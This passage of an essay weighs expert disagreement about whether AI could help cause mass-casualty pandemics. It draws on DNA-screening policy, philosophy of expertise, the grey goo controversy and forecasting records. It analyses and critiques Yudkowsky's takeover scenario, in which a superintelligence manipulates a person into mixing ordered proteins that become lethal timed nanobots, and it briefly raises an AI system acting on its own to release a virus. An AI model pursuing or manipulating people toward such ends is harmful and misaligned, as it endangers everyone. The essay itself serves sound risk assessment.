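People who disagree about the science can still agree on much of the policy. Wilke wants early detection of new pathogens, faster vaccine development, new antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air. Smith and Naam want vaccines and treatments, early warning and sterilised indoor air. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if no terrorist ever used AI. Kaelber's central argument is that the near-term danger from AI resembles the danger from nature and from older weapons programmes, so the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

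The case for measures that would help against any pandemic hardly depends on whether Smith's 10 percent is right. If the probability were a hundredth of that, 0.1 percent, and the virus killed nine in ten people, as in his story, the expected death toll would still be more than seven million. This calculation is rough, because 0.1 percent is as much a guess as 10 percent, but governments already spend money on pandemics, and a guess is enough to justify spending a little more.

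The numbers matter far more for restrictions with serious drawbacks. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Transformer that developers could leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of their models' training. He accepts that this would make the models less useful for some research, but thinks it is worth doing. Someone who shares Rodriques's hopes for medicine and doubts that AI could end the world would probably reject this. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants several layers of defence in place before anyone has proved that AI can help make such weapons. Waiting for proof would be reckless if Smith is right, but a society that acts on every unproved danger will lose treatments that could have saved lives.

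The virologist Angela Rasmussen objects to scenarios setting the terms of this choice. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, Rasmussen (2026) calls them "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says people use them when they have no evidence. She then retells the year's AI break-ins as though a virology laboratory had let its viruses escape into rival laboratories and foreign governments. She points out that virologists have to obey institutional, national and sometimes international rules, while AI companies largely supervise themselves. Her complaint about who has to prove that their work is safe is fair, but it doesn't show that Smith's scenario is impossible.

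It is also unclear how many experts share each view. Smith cites two 2026 surveys of experts in which, he says, biological risk doesn't stand out from dangers such as cyberattacks and political manipulation. He takes this as a sign of neglect, but the experts may have considered the risk and judged it no worse than the others. In a third survey, from the Institute for Security and Technology, 70 percent of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. Bettelheim and Owens report that the respondents worried most about less skilled groups and states. An expert could agree that AI meaningfully increases the risk and still side with Wilke, because a tiny risk may still be tiny after the increase. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) says that quite a few scientists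 consider existing safeguards sufficient.

### DNA screening and other policy

Screening DNA orders, the measure with the widest support, predates Smith's essay. It makes a virus harder to manufacture once someone has designed it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. According to Transformer, Donald Trump cancelled that order and issued another that would have extended the requirement to researchers without federal funding, but officials missed the deadline for writing the new rules. In early 2026 senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

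Screening appeals to nearly everyone because it doesn't depend on who is right about AI. It would stop a person who designed a virus with a chatbot and one who copied it from a textbook. Twist Bioscience's *Should we worry AI will create deadly bioweapons?* quotes James Diggans, who works for the DNA maker, as saying that screening works better when a company has more of the sequence to examine, and that at the scale of a whole genome it is "incredibly informative". His company benefits from public trust in screening. Screening also can't stop orders from a supplier that doesn't check, such as the unlicensed laboratory in Smith's story.

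Leaders of rival AI companies had also asked Congress for stronger protections before Smith's essay appeared, as Hart reports in *AI leaders call for tougher protections against AI-aided bioweapons*. Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing their models for help with biological weapons since well before that, so the biology clause in the White House Accord of 29 September can be explained without Smith's newsletter. If Smith had any effect, it was probably that more people heard of the problem.

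The insider warnings of September drew more attention to the subject. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needed to know that somebody was reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. AI companies were consulting federal officials about such risks voluntarily, and calls were growing to replace this with government reviews and safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was one candidate for that role.

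## Judging claims that cross several fields

Five years before he wrote about viruses, Noah Smith objected to the idea that people should keep out of each other's fields. He had seen someone on Twitter complain about "epistemic trespassers" and traced the phrase to the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Smith described Ballantyne's essay as a long argument for keeping to one's own field, and asked who decides where the boundaries between fields are.

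Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they aren't. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign. Ballantyne also includes a fellow philosopher, Colin McGinn, whose reviewers said he had written a book about disgust without knowing the research on it.

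For Ballantyne, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. This standard is harder to meet for what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, requires geologists, palaeontologists and climate scientists. Someone who knows she has mastered only one of the fields has a reason to be less confident in her answer.

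An expert who trespasses on another field might reply that the field has nothing useful to offer. Ballantyne accepts this about astrology, but warns that it is much easier to dismiss a field than to know enough about it to be right. She might also say that her own evidence settles the question, but then she must explain why everyone else is still arguing. Ballantyne expects trespassers to rely most on the claim that their skills carry over to the other field, so he looks at psychological research on whether skills transfer.

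Skills sometimes carry over, especially between similar tasks. In one experiment, schoolboys shooting at an underwater target adjusted faster when researchers moved it if they had learned how water bends light. But in another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare because they didn't see that the two had the same underlying structure. People also apply familiar methods to problems where those methods make no sense. When researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. Expertise in a related field can still help. Historians who didn't specialise in America judged documents about the American Revolution less well than those who did, but better than high-school students.

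Ballantyne objects to drawing confident conclusions about other fields, but not to investigating them. He suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions", and advises doing so with someone from the other field, who can say whether an answer sounds right. Smith's question about lanes still has some force, because someone has to decide which evidence a question needs, and specialists may be tempted to say it needs mostly theirs.

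### Four fields and nobody expert in all of them

Judging the claim that someone could use AI to kill millions of people with a virus or a chemical requires knowledge from many fields.

| Part of the claim | Who has evidence about it | What they must take from others |
|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do, and when | AI researchers and people who test models | Whether a good answer on a screen would work in a laboratory |
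| Whether the weapon can exist and somebody can make it | Virologists and chemists | How much a future AI system could work out without new experiments |
| Who would want to use it | Intelligence analysts and people who study terrorism | Which steps AI has made easier |
| How many people would die before others stopped it | Epidemiologists and public health officials | What an attacker could design to get round their defences |

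Predicting whether a future AI model will design a terrible virus requires knowledge of both AI and virology. An AI researcher who says that one will is speaking partly outside their field, as is a virologist who says that none will for decades, even if everything she says about viruses is correct. Claus Wilke, who has worked on both virus design and AI for proteins, has expertise in more rows of the table than most people, but not in the attackers' motives. If the danger is an AI system acting on its own, the third row concerns what that system would want, which no profession has a record of predicting correctly.

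Ballantyne notes in a footnote that experts can stay within their own subject by making conditional claims, of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". For example, "nobody could design such a virus without knowing the results of these experiments" is a claim about virology, while "nobody will design such a virus before 2050" also contains a forecast about AI. A listener can accept the first claim from a virologist and ask an AI researcher whether a model could do without the experiments.

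### How an outsider can choose between experts

Voters and ministers can't become virologists before they make up their minds. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who is going to remain one can reasonably trust one expert more than another, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how they deal with each other's
- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to judge them think, including credentials
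- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but she can notice whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other ignores them. Goldman thinks answering objections is modest evidence of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only show debating skill. In the dispute over viruses, she could check whether those who expect disaster have responded to the objection about missing experiments, and whether the doubters have addressed how fast AI is improving.

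To show how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Only 5 percent of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits. Judging speakers by their interests is hard in the debate over AI catastrophe because so many on every side have a company, a nonprofit, a newsletter or a research field to support.

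When hundreds of experts sign the same statement, how much their agreement should count depends on how independently they reached it. Suppose a layperson thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then an expert endorses it who would do so 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The layperson's confidence should rise to 80 percent. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same view, it should rise to about 94 percent (odds of 4 × 4, or 16 to 1). But if the second expert would repeat whatever the first one said, it should stay at 80 percent. According to Goldman, the second endorsement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

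People who warn of AI catastrophe often read the same forums and share funders, so a hundred of them are weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. The same goes for a hundred sceptics who learned their scepticism from the same few professors. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions doesn't always hold. This objection has some merit, because a person who agrees with Geoffrey Hinton after carefully comparing him with Yann LeCun has added a judgement about whom to trust, even if she then repeats everything Hinton says.

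Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence for judging them. A layperson can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can look up on the predicted day and see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction this way, but we can check what the same people said about how soon AI would pass a particular test. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that the whole approach reliably takes a layperson from uncertainty to a better-justified judgement.

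### Talking about a field without practising it

Experts judging claims outside their own field may get the best help from someone who understands a second field without working in it. In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work intelligently with those who do it.

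Collins himself is the standard example. In the mid-1990s he began spending time with physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, and after a few years he was having technical arguments with them. In 2006 *Nature* reported a test in which he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions and nine physicists tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins as the physicist. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) claim that conversation alone can teach someone to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, though they call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

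Collins also found a limit when he tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself. He ended up in a heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. A reviewer for Physics World thought that a physicist from another specialism would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could talk like the specialists, because people learn things by doing physics that they don't learn by talking about it.

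Collins and Evans's discussion of Cumbrian sheep farmers is the more useful part of their work for AI catastrophe. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the Cumbrian fells in 1986, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local farmers, who knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. The farmers had contributory expertise but no qualifications, and Collins and Evans point out that they didn't need to learn radiation science for the two kinds of knowledge to be combined. It would have been enough for the scientists to learn to talk to the farmers. An AI company could similarly hire a few people who understand virologists, without every virologist having to understand AI. Collins and Evans would make those people responsible for combining what the two fields know.

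They also say that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their specialism and should be treated there as ordinary citizens. This would apply to Stephen Hawking on superintelligence. The rule seems a little harsh given how the historians did, but a Nobel Prize in an unrelated subject should count for much less than it does on television.

### Grey goo

A scare about tiny self-copying machines shows what can happen when specialists examine an outsider's warning of catastrophe and enough time passes to see the outcome. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting reactive molecules in the right places. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours (36 doublings,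 and 2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion). In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of raw materials. Drexler warned that such machines could escape and consume living things, a danger he called the "gray goo problem".

The arithmetic behind grey goo is right, but it doesn't show that anybody could build the first assembler. Most of the people who spread the idea couldn't judge whether that was possible. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used it in *Wired* in April 2000 to argue that researchers should give up some lines of work. In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, but he wrote the following year that he had never used the expression and didn't believe in planet-eating robots.

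Richard Smalley could judge the chemistry better than Joy or the prince. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a ball-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he gave two reasons why assemblers wouldn't work. To place one atom, a machine would have to control all the atoms around it, and there wouldn't be room for that many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers, which would be made of atoms too.

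Drexler objected that his machines had no such fingers. He said they would hold whole reactive molecules and press them into place, and that enzymes in living cells already show that molecular machines can build things. Smalley replied in 2003 that controlling a reaction would take "something very much like an enzyme", a passage quoted in a later forum post, *Grey goo is unlikely*. But he argued that enzymes as we know them work in water, and that living things don't make steel or silicon crystals. By then the two were arguing about different machines. Smalley had good reasons to doubt that anyone could build assemblers soon, but he hadn't proved that every possible design would fail.

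Smalley also accused Drexler and people around him of having "scared our children". Smalley had campaigned for public money for nanotechnology and started a company to make carbon nanotubes, so by Goldman's test he had an interest in calming people down. Drexler had just as strong an interest in assemblers being possible, because he had built his career on them.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into nanotechnology in June 2003, two months after the headlines about the prince. The headlines may have led ministers to act sooner, but an official advisory body had already raised the subject in January. The working group was close to what Ballantyne recommends. An engineer chaired it, and the members included physicists, a specialist in lung disease, a psychologist who studied risk, a philosopher and an environmental campaigner.

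Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. It treated ordinary nanoparticles and nanotubes as a much greater concern, because companies were already making them and nobody knew enough about their effects on people's lungs. It recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals and that factories avoid releasing them. So a far-fetched scenario helped draw attention to a present danger, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Funding followed more slowly, and in 2007 the government's own science advisers complained that it had spent far too little on studying these particles.

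American federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.2 billion in 2005, despite fears of grey goo. Those fears reached the policy agenda, since a law passed in December 2003 called for a study of the technology's responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines. But hardly any of the money went to assemblers. Drexler said that the programme's leaders had shut his ideas out because they were afraid of being associated with goo. He may be right, but they would also have left assemblers out if they agreed with Smalley that such machines could not work.

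Drexler changed his mind about part of the danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories based on molecular machines wouldn't need anything that could copy itself in the wild. They thought this made an accident unlikely, though somebody might still build a self-copying machine on purpose. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

### Diamondoid bacteria

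In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky revived the idea of assemblers, this time designed by an AI system, in a widely read list of reasons to expect disaster. He described a superintelligence that orders proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory that makes "diamondoid bacteria", machines of diamond-like carbon that live on sunlight and air. These spread around the world, enter people's blood and "strike on a timer".

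titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined whether this could happen. The writer, who uses a pseudonym, is a computational physicist who simulates things at the nanoscale, and says plainly that this isn't the same as being an expert on the machines in question. He therefore put questions to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had worked on the experimental side. titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a tweet from September 2021 and guessed that Yudkowsky had invented it to make nanobots feel more real. A practitioner would have noticed at once that it wasn't a term from the field, much as Collins's physicists were listening for the wrong word.

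In diamondoid mechanosynthesis, a very fine tip presses reactive molecules onto a surface, one after another, to build a diamond structure. By 2023 experimenters had moved single atoms on silicon, but nobody had built even a simple diamond machine part, and few people were still trying. titotal concluded that an AI system was unlikely to invent working nanobots quickly because so many basic experiments remained.

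Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had offered the bacteria only as an example of what an AI much smarter than people might do, and that it would do something else if the bacteria proved impossible. titotal replied that he had investigated only "one specific method" and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. Both sides are right that refuting one route to a catastrophe leaves the others open.

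But Yudkowsky had called the scenario his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. That claim fails if the bacteria can't work, whereas an illustration like the paperclip maximiser can make its point even if it's impossible. Without the bacteria, the remaining claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to kill everyone. Chemists can't test that claim, so readers shouldn't think of it as supported by chemistry.

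Yudkowsky had a good reply to experts who say that something is too hard for a machine. He recalled critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it in 2020. Those critics certainly underestimated AI. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century, and nobody has a similar collection for diamond machine parts.

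### A tournament that changed few minds

The critics' mistake about proteins raises the question of how good experts' forecasts usually are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The table gives the median estimates, with those of the specialists in each subject in the middle column.

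| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |
| An engineered disease kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered disease causes human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

The specialists' estimate of the chance that AI would end humanity was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. For an engineered disease, it was a hundred times as high. The participants then spent months explaining their reasons, working in teams and trying to persuade each other, with prizes for doing it well, but hardly anyone changed their estimates. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. After two months of reading and discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an AI catastrophe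 this century at about 20 percent, and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent.

Each group had an explanation for the other's estimates. People who specialise in AI catastrophe probably chose the subject because it already worried them, which would make their estimates too high. Superforecasters are used to questions where things mostly carry on as before, and many knew little about AI, which would make their estimates too low. In Ballantyne's terms, the superforecasters were relying on their skill at forecasting elections and oil prices to carry over to forecasting the end of the world, where they had no record.

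Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been settled. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. But over all the settled questions the two groups did about equally well, and the more accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried about extinction. So we can't use Goldman's preferred test to decide whose figures in the table to believe.

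### Five years early

For a narrower study published in July 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which the experts expected to happen in 2030.

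In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat nearly all the virologists on SecureBio's test, about five years earlier than experts had forecast only a few months before. The experts knew a great deal about virology, but most knew little about how quickly AI was improving.

We can conclude that the risk is now 1.5 percent a year only if the experts were right about what the test result would mean, and this part of their forecast is in doubt too. AI made no significant difference to the novices in the randomised laboratory trial, so a high score may matter less than the experts supposed. They could reasonably respond to the news by raising their estimate or by deciding that they had picked the wrong warning sign. Their remedy is the same either way, since they thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders, together with better safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

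### The Riemann hypothesis and the laboratory

A lack of knowledge about AI can't explain the most striking wrong forecast. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, has worked extensively with AI and with Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Tao suggested 2050 as a date for AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. About a month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with one of the company's unreleased models. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and had passed the checks by the next day, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

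Tao was not alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that days before the announcement, the central estimate for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Forecasters had barely adjusted to OpenAI's release in October of solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Even Anthropic's Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05 percent. After the proof, a betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another major open problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction.

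These misses are a good reason to distrust anyone's prediction of when AI will be able to do something, including a biologist's. They are weaker evidence about laboratory work. Yudkowsky, who sees the proof as a warning sign, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Häggström names software and cybersecurity as the other fields where AI has advanced most in the past year, and computers can check both programs and proofs.

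How much AI speeds up physical research depends on whether it reduces the number of experiments needed or only the time spent thinking between them. Suppose a drug laboratory can test ten molecules a week and one in a thousand works. Finding one will take about 100 weeks, and an AI system that thinks a million times faster than the staff won't change that if it chooses molecules no better than they do. If half of the molecules it chooses work, the laboratory will almost certainly find one in the first week. Something similar has already happened with designed proteins, so specialists who assume that experiments will always be slow may be wrong again.

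AI became good at working with proteins by learning from experiments that people had already done, and it could improve further because laboratories can test a protein safely in a week. There are no such past experiments for a virus meant to spread through a city, and laboratories can't safely run new ones. An AI system might still manage to design one by using simulations or reasoning from natural epidemics. A virologist who doubts this could say which results a simulation would have to predict correctly to change her mind, and AI researchers could then try to predict them.
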